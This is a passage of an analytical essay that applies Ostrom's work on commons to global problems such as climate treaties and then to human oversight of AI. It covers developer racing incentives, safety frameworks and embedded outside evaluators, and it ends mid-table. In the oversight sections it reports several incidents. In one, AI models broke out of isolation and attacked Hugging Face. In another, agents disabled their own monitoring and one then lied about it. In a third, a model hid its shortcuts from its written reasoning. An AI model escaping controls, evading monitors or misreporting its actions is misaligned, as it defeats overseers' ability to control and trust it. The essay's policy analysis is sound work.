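In *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons*, Michael McGinnis and Ostrom gave three reasons to expect that lessons from villages apply to international cooperation. Many of the problems are alike in substance, their underlying logic is similar, and a global arrangement that undermines local cooperation is unlikely to last. But Ostrom wrote in 2002 that ocean fisheries, the atmosphere and other global commons come closest to the situation the conventional theory assumes, in which users cannot communicate or build trust.

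*Revisiting the Commons* (Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, 1999) listed further difficulties. Global resources have billions of users from many cultures, and rich and poor countries often want different things. Technology and population change so fast that past lessons become less useful. Users who ruin a global resource also can't move to another, as villagers who ruined a pasture sometimes could.

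Shared resources also affect one another. Manufacturers replaced many chemicals that damaged the ozone layer with substitutes that do not, but these substitutes strongly warm the climate, and governments needed a further agreement in 2016 to limit them.

International law makes the minimum coalition much larger. A treaty binds only the countries that accept it, so any government whose participation is essential can hold out for special privileges. If 200 countries each had an independent 99 percent chance of accepting a treaty, the chance that all would accept it would be only 13 percent.

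The psychologist Paul Stern pointed out that farmers who drain their own aquifer suffer the consequences themselves, while much of the harm from greenhouse gases falls on people in other countries or later generations (Stern (2011), in *Design principles for global commons*). In Ostrom's inequality, a coal company's D may be negative even before it counts the cost of negotiating. The people whose agreement matters most may therefore have the least reason to agree. Most people also emit these gases as a side effect of driving or heating their homes, so they may not think of themselves as users of a shared resource.

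People also can't learn much by trial and error when managing the climate, because carbon dioxide affects it for at least a thousand years after they emit it. A village, by contrast, may see within a few years whether a new grazing rule is working.

Stern nevertheless thought that most of Ostrom's design principles for lasting commons could apply globally if he adapted them.

| Principle for local commons | Stern's view of it at global scale |
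|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Not meaningful for something like the atmosphere, although national borders still matter for enforcement |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Possibly useful: because carbon dioxide lasts so long, a country could have a total budget for 40 years instead of a target for one year |
| A say in the rules | Everyone affected cannot take part, so the range of affected groups should have a meaningful role |
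| Monitoring | Monitors should be independent of the main users and answer to the people affected |
| Graduated sanctions and ways to settle disputes | Still important, but the parties may live under different legal systems or in different centuries |
| Recognition and nested groups | Higher authorities should give local bodies knowledge and other help, and stop them from pushing costs onto others |

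Stern changed the rule about monitors because it suits a village, where a guard who answers to the users also answers to the people whom overuse would hurt. An oil company knows a lot about its own emissions, but it has a reason to under-report them and may suffer little of the damage. Monitoring also has to cover the whole world, or a company can move a polluting factory to a country where nobody checks.

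He added four principles. Governments should invest in science, bring scientists together with the people affected, plan to revise their institutions, and combine several types of institution. He offered the same list for the risks of emerging technologies, where it is also hard to know in advance what to monitor.

Stern's list has much less evidence behind it than Ostrom's. Ostrom compared successes with failures, but Stern noted that there are few successes to compare among global commons. His principles are sensible inferences from local cases and from research on environmental policy, but nobody has tested them on dozens of global agreements.

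### A treaty that nobody can enforce

The economist Scott Barrett asked which agreements countries would keep if no higher authority could force them to. In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998), each country chooses whether to join a treaty, and the countries that join then do whatever is best for them as a group.

Suppose each of 100 identical countries can make one cut in pollution. A cut costs the country that makes it 10 and brings every country, including that one, a benefit of 4. No country would make the cut alone, because it would lose 6. If z countries make the cut, each of them earns

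4z − 10

and each of the others earns 4z. If all 100 do so, they earn 390 each.

A treaty among three countries is stable because no member gains by leaving. Each member earns 12 − 10 = 2. If one leaves, the remaining two would each earn 8 − 10 = −2 by continuing, so they stop, and the country that left drops from 2 to 0.

A treaty among four is not stable. Each member earns 6, but if one leaves, the other three still earn 2 each by continuing to cut. The country that left earns 12, twice what it earned as a member. The three could threaten to stop cutting if it leaves, but carrying out the threat would hurt them, so the fourth country has no reason to believe it. So only three of the 100 countries sign. They earn 2 each and the other 97 earn 12 each, for a total of 1,170, compared with 39,000 if every country made the cut.

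All 100 countries would stay in the treaty only if a cut cost almost as much as it is worth to the whole world. If it cost 398, each country would gain 2 when all 100 took part. If one left, the remaining 99 would each earn 396 − 398 = −2 by continuing, so they would stop. Barrett concludes more generally that a treaty can sustain full cooperation among nearly all countries only when the total gain is small.

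Barrett found that the result holds even if every country obeys every treaty it signs, because no norm obliges a country to sign. But his model assumes that countries are identical and offers little insight into partial cooperation. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) found, in a later model, that a treaty can attract many members, and gain more over time, if it does not require full cooperation. The drawback is that broad agreements tend to be shallow and short-lived.

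A treaty among a few countries can be much stronger. By the early twentieth century, hunters had nearly wiped out the fur seals of the North Pacific, partly because Canadian and Japanese crews killed them at sea. In 1911 the United States, Russia, Japan and Britain (acting for Canada) banned hunting the seals at sea. *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, a study from the United Nations food agency (FAO), explains that the two countries where the seals bred gave Canada and Japan a share of the pelts. If a country broke the treaty and the four could not agree on a remedy, any of them could give notice to end it. Ending it would have hurt all four, so each had a strong reason to comply.

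### Ozone and climate

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the usual example of global success. It restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. CFCs damage the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. According to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy* (2019), 24 countries negotiated the protocol and every member of the United Nations later ratified it. Rich countries phased out CFCs by 1995, and the rest of the world did so by 2010.

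| | Ozone layer | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| **Who has to act** | Mainly the makers and industrial users of a small group of chemicals | Nearly every business, household and government |
| **Cost** | Small compared with the benefits, even for a large country acting alone | High for countries that rely on coal, oil and gas, while most of the benefit goes to others |
| **Substitutes** | Industry could replace CFCs in most uses within a few years | Replacing fossil fuels takes decades, although solar and wind power are now much cheaper |
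| **Trade penalties** | Members may not trade CFCs, or products containing them, with non-members | None in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 or the Paris Agreement of 2015 |

Before 1987, concentrations of the main ozone-damaging chemicals were rising faster than those of carbon dioxide. Dietz and colleagues reported in 2003 that concentrations of the ozone-damaging chemicals had levelled off, but those of carbon dioxide have continued to rise. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, and Canada withdrew from it in 2011. Under the Paris Agreement, each country sets its own target.

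The Montreal Protocol may owe much of its success to how little sacrifice it required. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that taking part would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits. If the United States had taken the same steps alone, it would still have gained $1,373 billion, 65 times the cost. FAO concludes that the treaty may have achieved little more than countries would have done without it.

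That conclusion is too strong, because action by other countries was worth another $2,202 billion to the United States by the same estimate, and some of those countries had less reason to act alone. The treaty set up a fund to help poorer countries with the cost. Its trade ban gave countries outside the treaty a reason to join and kept production from moving abroad. Still, judging by these figures, copying the treaty's penalties would probably not have been enough to make a climate agreement equally successful.

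The economist William Nordhaus proposed a climate club whose members would give trade benefits only to one another (*Earth stewardship*, 2022). In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) found that linking trade to climate creates, at best, a coordination game. Countries might then all join or all stay out, like the ferry companies that would each go slowly if the other did. A club also needs members whose trade matters to the others. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* recommends negotiating with only the twenty or so largest emitters, so that fewer countries have to agree.

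### The case for many centres of decision

Ostrom favoured polycentric governance, in which several decision-making centres at different levels each have some independence. She did not think people should wait for a global treaty before cutting emissions. Cities, companies and regions could act while governments negotiated, and others could copy what worked.

Ostrom and colleagues argued that one advantage of many groups trying different rules is that a disaster for all of them is much less likely, although each group is as likely to make an error as before. Suppose ten regions each choose a different forest rule, and each rule has an independent 20 percent chance of failing. On average, two forests fail, and the chance of losing all ten is about one in ten million. If all ten regions had to use the same rule, the average would still be two, but the chance of losing every forest would be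 20 percent.

Evidence also comes from commons larger than a village. Lobster fishers in Maine strongly influenced the state's rules, and compliance was very high. Fishers in the same waters complied much less with rules for cod and similar fish, which officials had based on models the fishers did not believe. Dietz and colleagues think the lobster rules probably prevented a collapse, but they don't credit the rules with the large rise in catches after 1986. On the grasslands of northern Asia, Mongolia let herders keep their traditional group property and seasonal movements, and about a tenth of the land was degraded. More than a third was degraded in the Chinese part of the region, and about three quarters in the Russian part, where the state had imposed permanent settlements.

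Critics doubt that lessons from such cases apply to the whole planet. The political scientist Eduardo Araral argued in 2014 that Ostrom's findings apply to small, locally governed commons and that Hardin may have been right about large ones. Barrett also warned against extrapolating from her cases, because in those cases a government could step in. Even at Alanya, national legislation had given authority over the fishery to the cooperative.

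The argument about separate mistakes also fails for the atmosphere. If one of ten regions ruins its forest, the other nine still have theirs, but emissions from any region warm all ten. Stern adds that local independence can do harm when a government or company can shift its burdens onto others. For example, a city that closes a steelworks achieves little if it then buys the same steel from a dirtier plant abroad.

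Polycentric governance is most promising where cutting emissions also brings local benefits, such as cleaner air or lower fuel bills. In the example with 100 countries, a cut costs a country 10 and brings it a benefit of 4. If the cut also gave that country cleaner air worth 7, its total benefit would be 11, and it would make the cut without a treaty. Cheaper solar panels have a similar effect because they lower the cost of a cut. But some measures, such as capturing carbon dioxide and burying it, bring few local benefits, so countries still need a way to share their cost.

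## Whether AI developers and states could organise to keep human oversight

AI developers keep their systems under human control by testing models before release, recording what AI agents do and stopping the ones that misbehave. This takes time and computing power, so a developer that does less of it can move faster, while people everywhere share the added risk. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that AI may soon advance faster than people can understand or control it. They said that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development.

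In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2026) argues that racing may be a dominant strategy. A developer can take a decisive lead by racing if its rivals hold back, but if they race, it has to race too or lose its market. A state in the same position would fear for its security. Dasdan calls this claim plausible but concedes that he has not established it. He cites a model in which the race is a prisoner's dilemma under some conditions and an assurance game under others, and Katzke and Futerman's argument that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it could trust the other to do the same.

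### What oversight protects

De Neufville and Baum (2021), in *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, warned against treating all AI problems alike. They distinguished problems by whether individual and group interests conflict, by the kind of good at stake, and by whether the result depends on everyone's combined effort, the best single effort or the weakest one. Human oversight protects at least three different goods.

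Safety from an AI catastrophe is a public good, so developers have too little reason to pay for it.

Public trust in AI is like a shared fishery. Every developer draws on it when asking people to let AI handle their medical records or bank accounts, and one developer's failure can leave less trust for the others. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The government then began planning stricter rules for AI, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (*Information Age*, 2026). Those rules would presumably bind OpenAI's rivals too.

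Oversight also protects people's influence over the institutions they live under. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. An office that replaces ten clerks with a reliable AI system saves money and barely reduces institutions' overall need for people. Much as in Hardin's pasture, people could lose most of their leverage if millions of offices do the same, even if there is no accident and no AI misbehaves.

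### What developers lose by their own failures

Developers bear part of the cost of their own accidents, so some oversight is in their own interest. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, warn that competition could lead AI companies to invest too little in safety, but note that customers, liability law and regulation encourage them to invest more. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, add that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, and that a careful company is better prepared for new laws.

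Whether a developer keeps a human check out of self-interest depends on how much it would itself lose in an accident. Suppose dropping the check saves the developer $2 billion and adds a 1 percent chance of an accident. If the accident would cost the developer $300 billion, its expected loss is $3 billion, so it keeps the check. If the accident would cost the developer $150 billion and everyone else $850 billion, the developer's expected loss is only $1.5 billion, so it drops the check, even though the total expected loss is $10 billion.

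A company also cannot lose more than it is worth. A purely self-interested company worth $1 trillion would pay at most $10 billion to remove a 1 percent chance of disaster. If the disaster would cost the world $50 trillion, removing that chance is worth $500 billion to the world. So private incentives to prevent disasters fall furthest short for the worst ones. They are also weak for the gradual loss of human influence, because a company that replaces people with a system that works well has not suffered a failure.

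OpenAI's response to an incident in July 2026 shows that a developer will sometimes slow down on its own. During a cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards, its models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had instructed the models to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold.

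OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which it estimated takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. A developer that monitored everything could do only about 83 percent as much work with the same chips (1/1.2 = 0.83). OpenAI accepted both the pause and the extra computing without waiting for its rivals to do the same, which is hard to explain if racing is always the best choice. But it had just had a very public failure, and a two-week pause is a much smaller sacrifice than a year's pause would be.

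### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Many developers publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will test and restrict dangerous models. Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with such a framework in October 2025. At least six of them, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, explicitly or implicitly compared the risk from their own models with the risk from competitors' models.

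OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a highly capable model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the rival.

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic promised less when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the new approach to a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and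 the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it expects to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and some of its promises depend on what its rivals do.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no rival will soon have one | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
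| All rivals with such models, or close to having them, have strong safety measures | To match or exceed their measures, and to delay until it can |
| One rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |
| A close rival is racing with weak safeguards | No specific promise to delay, though it would strongly consider pausing |

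In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objected that Anthropic is no longer committed to withholding a potentially unsafe model if someone else has released one first. The objection is fair, because a promise matters most when it is hard to keep. But rivals have little reason to rely on a promise that a company expects to break under pressure.

A company's promise to be careful if its rivals are could fit either an assurance game or a repeated prisoner's dilemma, so the written policies alone cannot show which game the companies are in. A company might also publish such a promise just for the goodwill.

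### When a rival's carelessness makes care pointless

Developers' incentives to keep human oversight depend largely on how the risks from different developers combine. For example, two developers might each save 2 by dropping their human checks, but each would lose 100 in a disaster.

| Effect of dropping checks on the chance of disaster | Best choice if the other keeps its checks | Best choice if the other drops them | Result |
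|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer that drops them adds 1.5 percentage points | Drop | Drop | Prisoner's dilemma |
| The chance rises by 5 points if either or both drop them | Keep | Drop | Assurance game |
| Each developer that drops them adds 5 points | Keep | Keep | Checks pay for themselves |

Suppose two AI developers would each save 2 by dropping their checks and lose 100 in a disaster. If each developer that drops its checks adds 1.5 percentage points to the chance of disaster, it saves 2 and takes on an expected loss of only 1.5. Both therefore drop their checks, and each loses 3 to save 2. If the chance of disaster instead depends only on the less careful developer, and rises by 5 percentage points when either drops its checks, keeping them is worth 5 to a developer while the other does the same, but nothing once the other has stopped.

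OpenAI's clause makes most sense if safety depends on the least careful developer. OpenAI argues in its framework that a reckless rival would limit how much OpenAI's safeguards could reduce the risk. Williams and colleagues point out that many risks do not depend only on the least careful developer. Harmful health advice, for example, reaches more people if a second company also relaxes its safeguards, and two models with different strengths can do more damage together than either could alone. For these risks, a developer's safeguards still help after a rival has dropped its own. OpenAI's argument is stronger for a disaster that one uncontrolled system could cause by itself.

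Even where the argument is sound, developers may apply it wrongly because they often cannot tell how capable a rival's model is or how well the rival protects it. If a developer watches five rivals and has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging each one careless, it has a 41 percent chance of finding at least one false reason to relax. Williams and colleagues also fear that many small concessions could add up. Twenty successive 3 percent increases in risk would raise the total by 81 percent. OpenAI's rule that it must stay safer than the rival slows this process but does not stop the rival from relaxing further.

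### Ostrom's eleven conditions applied to AI

The conditions Ostrom listed in 2002 give a rough idea of whether developers or states are likely to organise. She set no threshold for meeting them, and the grades below are judgements.

| Condition | Developers | States |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement is still feasible | Good | Good |
| Cheap indicators | Poor | Poor |
| Predictability | Poor | Poor |
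| Limited extent | Partial | Partial |
| Dependence | Partial | Partial |
| Shared understanding | Partial | Partial |
| Patience | Poor | Poor |
| Similar interests among the powerful | Partial | Poor |
| Trust | Poor | Poor |
| Autonomy | Partial | Good |
| Experience of organising | Partial | Good |

Improvement is still feasible because people can stop the systems. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI halted much of the work in which its models could run code, then decided case by case what could safely resume. People may lose this ability if AI takes over AI research, as the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* fear.

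Reliable indicators are much harder to find. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of trouble. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have overestimated its improvement.

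Developers also struggle to tell when a model has become dangerous. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had passed a threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. It revised its definition of the current threshold in April and again in July. One of OpenAI's thresholds for dangerous self-improvement is a fivefold speed-up in progress, sustained for several months. The forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that this threshold would be reached too late. Seven months at that speed would bring almost three years of ordinary progress. OpenAI also lists an earlier warning sign, an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. Governments generally know less than developers about what happens inside a company.

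AI progress has also been hard to predict. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters, who have outstanding forecasting records, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies reached $100 billion by July. Todd had predicted that models would score 32 percent on a hard mathematics benchmark by the end of the year, but they reached 94 percent by September. Company leaders, by contrast, were slightly too optimistic. An agreement that takes years to negotiate would have to cover systems whose abilities most forecasters had not expected.

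AI also has no clear boundary. Training the largest models takes specialised chips and big data centres, which outsiders can partly observe. But anyone who has a finished model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can copy them and run the model elsewhere.

The developers depend on AI to different degrees. OpenAI and Anthropic earn nearly all their money from it and would suffer badly if the public turned against it, while Google and Meta earn most of theirs from advertising. States increasingly rely on AI for economic growth and defence, which gives them a reason to protect their access to it, but not necessarily to keep people in charge of it.

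Developers have come closer to a shared understanding of the danger. On 9 September, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) described OpenAI's wish for a slower race. Three days later, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). But *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. Opinion was also divided within Meta, whose chief scientist signed the employees' statement while its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that preaching doom and centralising control was more dangerous (Huxiu, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车*).

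A developer that expects someone to win the race soon has less reason to give up profit now for profit later. Suppose it sees a 30 percent chance each year that the contest will end for good. Next year's profits then have at most 0.7 times the weight of this year's. In the first ferry example, restraint required a weight of at least 0.5, so it could survive if rivals discovered cheating within a year. If discovery took two years, the weight would be at most 0.7² = 0.49, and restraint would narrowly fail. But a lead may not be permanent, since, as Dasdan notes, rivals can copy, steal or independently discover AI capabilities. Even a leader therefore has some reason to care about later rounds.

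The most powerful developers share an interest in avoiding disaster, but each may think it will win a race. Suppose two developers could earn 40 each by going slowly. If they race, there is a 30 percent chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing, and otherwise the winner gets 100 and the loser gets nothing. With equal chances of winning, each would expect 35 on average from racing, so both should prefer to go slowly. But a developer that puts its chance of beating its rival at 60 percent expects 42. If both are that confident, both will race, although they cannot both be right. States have another reason to race because, in Dasdan's assessment, almost every advance in civilian AI also has military uses.

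Developers have little trust in one another, partly because each writes its own promises and judges whether it has kept them. OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development of a model with a "Critical" level of capability until it has specified suitable safeguards. After the Hugging Face incident, experts said OpenAI's models appeared to have reached that level, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). OpenAI first concluded on 7 August that a model called Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and its *Path to Astra* confirmed in September that it did. Some work on Astra had continued under stricter security. This may have complied with the framework if OpenAI had already specified the safeguards, but a rival would have found it hard to tell.

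Developers can set their own safety policies but have less freedom to agree on a joint one, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit output. A pact to delay new models could look like one of the cartels Olson described. States, by contrast, have no higher authority that can overrule them.

States also have the most experience of organising, because they have negotiated arms control treaties for decades. Dasdan thinks AI is less suited to such treaties than nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on most of the eight dimensions he considers. Software is harder to inspect than nuclear material, and leading in AI brings prestige, whereas using chemical weapons brings disgrace. Developers have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and some have tested one another's models. They also learn from one another's policies. OpenAI, for instance, adopted reports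 on capabilities and safeguards that parallel Anthropic's.

Developers are better placed to organise than an anonymous crowd of herdsmen, but they lack some of the conditions that made monitoring easy in villages. Irrigators could see whether a neighbour's gate was open, but developers may be unable to tell what their own models are doing, let alone a rival's.

### A few leaders and many followers

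Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, which makes it easier for them to organise because each knows whom it has to persuade and can see what the others release. One of them might gain enough from better monitoring methods to develop them alone and publish them, like the largest member of one of Olson's privileged groups. Agreement is still difficult. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took employees through three proposals for pacing AI that the industry had discussed. The article predicted that OpenAI would find it even harder to get every leading developer to agree on a method than to work out how to pace AI.

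Other developers follow the leaders closely. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed strong reasoning performance and released smaller models for others to use, which Dasdan takes as a sign that a technical lead may not last. If the leaders slow down, followers can catch up. But Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that American restraint would slow Chinese companies too. They would gain less from training their own models on the outputs of American ones (distillation) and from stealing American models and methods, because both would be less advanced.

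Suppose the leaders are eight months ahead and pause for a year. A follower that kept up its usual pace would pass them after eight months. If half its progress had come from copying the leaders, it would advance by only six months during the pause, and the leaders would still be two months ahead. The leaders therefore lose less ground by pausing if followers rely on copying them, but they would still lose most of their lead. Anthropic's promise to hold back when it is ahead would probably lapse before the pause ended, since it lasts only while the company believes its lead is significant.

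Open weights create a further problem because once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor it or switch it off. They can also try to train its safeguards away. A pact among those leading AI development could slow the arrival of new models, but it would not recall copies people have already downloaded.

Millions of employers, hospitals and government offices, rather than the leaders, decide how much to delegate to AI. Hardly any of them could noticeably change the overall result, which makes them a latent group in Olson's sense. A few companies might agree to test their models more carefully, which could prevent accidents but do little to preserve the human influence that Kulveit and colleagues worry about. Keeping people involved in decisions would require rules for the users of AI as well as its makers.

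### Whether lost oversight can return

Ostrom expected users to organise only after they had seen substantial scarcity. AI has already produced public warnings. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June. A few days later, the company described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, ABC News, 2026). One of these agents then falsely denied doing so.

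The damage so far has been limited, and the response has been fast compared with the time a fishing village takes to organise. The four companies endorsed a slower pace less than two months after the Hugging Face incident. However, the public often learned of incidents late, and Australia's government heard about June's Medicare breach only in September. Endorsing a slower pace is also much easier than reaching an agreement. An endorsement might be enough in an assurance game, but it would change nothing by itself in a prisoner's dilemma.

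Some lost oversight is easy to restore, because a company that still controls its computers can add checks again whenever it is willing to pay for them. Before the July incident, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. Afterwards it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and for all tests in which its more capable models use tools.

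Other losses would take years to reverse. A tax office that lets AI assess every return for a decade may have nobody left who can do the work or recognise a bad decision. It could train new staff, but only if somebody still knew enough to teach them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people who had lost their economic leverage would also have to win back influence from institutions that no longer needed them.

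Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that humanity could not learn from an existential catastrophe and install better safeguards afterwards. Alanya's fishers, by contrast, could spend more than ten years trying out rules because their fishery survived a bad season. Developers and states can also learn by trial and error from small incidents, but they do not know how many they will get before a serious one.

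Two major arms control treaties took decades to reach. Governments signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, 23 years after the first use of nuclear weapons, and the comprehensive ban on chemical weapons came 78 years after their first large-scale use in 1915. In both cases, people had already seen what the weapons could do. Dasdan argues that rules for the most powerful AI would have to be in place before anyone deploys it, and he suspects that the time between the first credible evidence of danger and deployment will be much shorter than the decades those treaties took.

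## Monitoring, sanctions and outside authority in AI oversight

Like irrigators who share a canal, AI developers who want to hold one another to their promises need to know whom the rules cover, who checks compliance and what happens to anyone who cheats. Ostrom's eight design principles address these questions. Researchers have started to apply the principles to AI, though mostly to the sharing of data and computing power.

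*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) restates all eight principles for AI, with data, computing power, models, knowledge and energy as the shared resources. For example, several hospitals might pool their patients' scans in a cooperative and decide together who may train a model on them. Copying the scans doesn't use them up, but labelling, storing and documenting them takes staff and money, and members can free ride on that work. Such a cooperative could follow every principle and still supply data for an AI system that nobody can stop.

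*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) comes closer to human oversight by treating Ostrom's principles as rules that keep people and AI agents working towards their organisation's goals. Such rules could help a company control its own agents, but they are less useful if the company's goal is to beat its rivals, because obedient agents would help it race.

AI oversight requires developers and the organisations that use their systems to restrain themselves, but much of the risk falls on other people. By contrast, a farmer who helped write the rules for an irrigation canal stood to lose his own crop if they failed. This difference causes many of the difficulties in applying Ostrom's principles to AI.

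### Whom the rules cover

The first principle is that boundaries should be clear. Laws on advanced AI often set them by the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Both thresholds cover a small number of well-known companies.

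The boundary becomes much less clear once a model's weights are public. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led all open-weight models on one index of AI progress. Moonshot had published the weights about a month earlier, so anyone with enough computers could already run the model or train it further.

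Guidelines that the European Commission issued in 2025 suggest treating someone who retrains a public model as its developer if the retraining uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, they would take on a developer's duties only if the retraining used more than 10²⁵, although training a model to ignore its safeguards can take a tiny fraction of that.

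Ostrom's principle therefore fits the companies that train the largest models but not everyone who can run one. A rule about testing is most likely to work if it applies before the weights become public, while one known company still controls every copy.

### Who pays and who decides

Under the second principle, rules should suit local conditions, and people who benefit more should contribute more. In Törbel, owners contributed to the pasture's upkeep in proportion to their cattle. California's law similarly places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. But no rule makes everyone who benefits from a safer AI system share the cost of its safeguards.

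The cost of outside checks also falls unevenly. Donors pay for the work of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models from some of the richest companies in the world, though the companies give it free access to their models. METR says it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

Anthropic has taken a different route by partnering with the consulting company Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture, although it says pooled or government funding would be better.

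Pooled funding would bring the arrangement closer to Törbel's. Suppose three developers have annual revenues of $100 billion, $60 billion and $20 billion, and evaluating all of them costs $180 million. A levy of 0.1 percent of revenue would cover that cost, with the developers paying $100 million, $60 million and $20 million. The evaluators would receive the same money whatever they found, and no developer could save money by choosing a more lenient evaluator.

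Under the third principle, most people who live under the rules have a say in changing them. Each AI company writes its own safety policy, and outsiders have no vote on it. Americans and Europeans can at least elect legislators who regulate developers, but a patient in Kenya whose clinic depends on an American model cannot.

Garrido-Merchán thinks this principle most sharply separates a commons from a company, where owners set the rules, and from a regulator, which sets them by statute. By that standard, a pact among developers would be self-governance only in a narrow sense, because most of the people at risk would have no say in it. That is why Stern wanted the range of affected groups to have a meaningful role in managing global risks. For AI, this could mean giving patients, workers and smaller countries seats on the body that decides what evaluators examine.

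### Monitors inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm while only the company's staff are using it. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model. And a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

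In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI on 12 September.

Anthropic started with METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and a place to work.

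These terms are a real improvement on the previous ones, under which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. They saw only Anthropic's internal report on the risks, and the company could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and they did not change their conclusions.

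On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced four organisations that OpenAI had chosen: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research studies whether models secretly work against their developers, Transluce studies how models behave, and Goodfire studies what happens inside them.

| Evaluator | What it can examine | Limits on what it can publish |
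|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and systems, with access like an employee's | Anthropic can redact, but METR can disclose this and explain whether its findings depended on the missing material |
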